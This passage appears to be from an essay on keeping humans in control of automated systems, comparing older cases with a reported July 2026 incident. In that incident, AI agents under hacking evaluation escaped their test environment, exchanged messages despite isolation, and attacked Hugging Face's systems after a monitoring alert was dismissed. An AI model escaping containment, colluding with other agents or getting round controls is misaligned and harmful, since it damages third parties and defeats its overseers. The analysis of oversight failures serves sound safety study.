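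Scharre advised keeping a person in the loop, at least as a fail-safe. He preferred "centaur" teams, which would combine a machine's speed and precision with a person's ability to adapt. He was reasoning partly by analogy, since he noted that autonomous weapons generally did not exist when he wrote in 2016 and that their drawbacks and benefits were still speculative.

Bostrom's and Scharre's recommendations suit different dangers. A human fail-safe works when a machine pauses between harmful actions, but not when a market collapses in seconds. An automatic safeguard can act that quickly, but it works only if somebody has foreseen the danger. The Patriot case shows a weakness in each. The crew could have refused to fire but had no reason to, and the computer relied on criteria for recognising a missile that people had set in advance.

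In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two of whom work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had only six days at OpenAI's offices. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. As at Knight, an early warning did not prevent the harm. OpenAI's technical report says that a monitoring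 tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Like the operators at Natanz, OpenAI's staff had the power and the time to intervene but did not understand what they were dealing with. The case differs more from the older ones in how the harm came about. Knight's router and the Morris worm followed steps that a programmer had written, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to get past the controls. People had trained the agents, set their tasks and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the origin claim still holds, but a supervisor who knew of those decisions could have predicted much less about what the agents would do than in the older cases.
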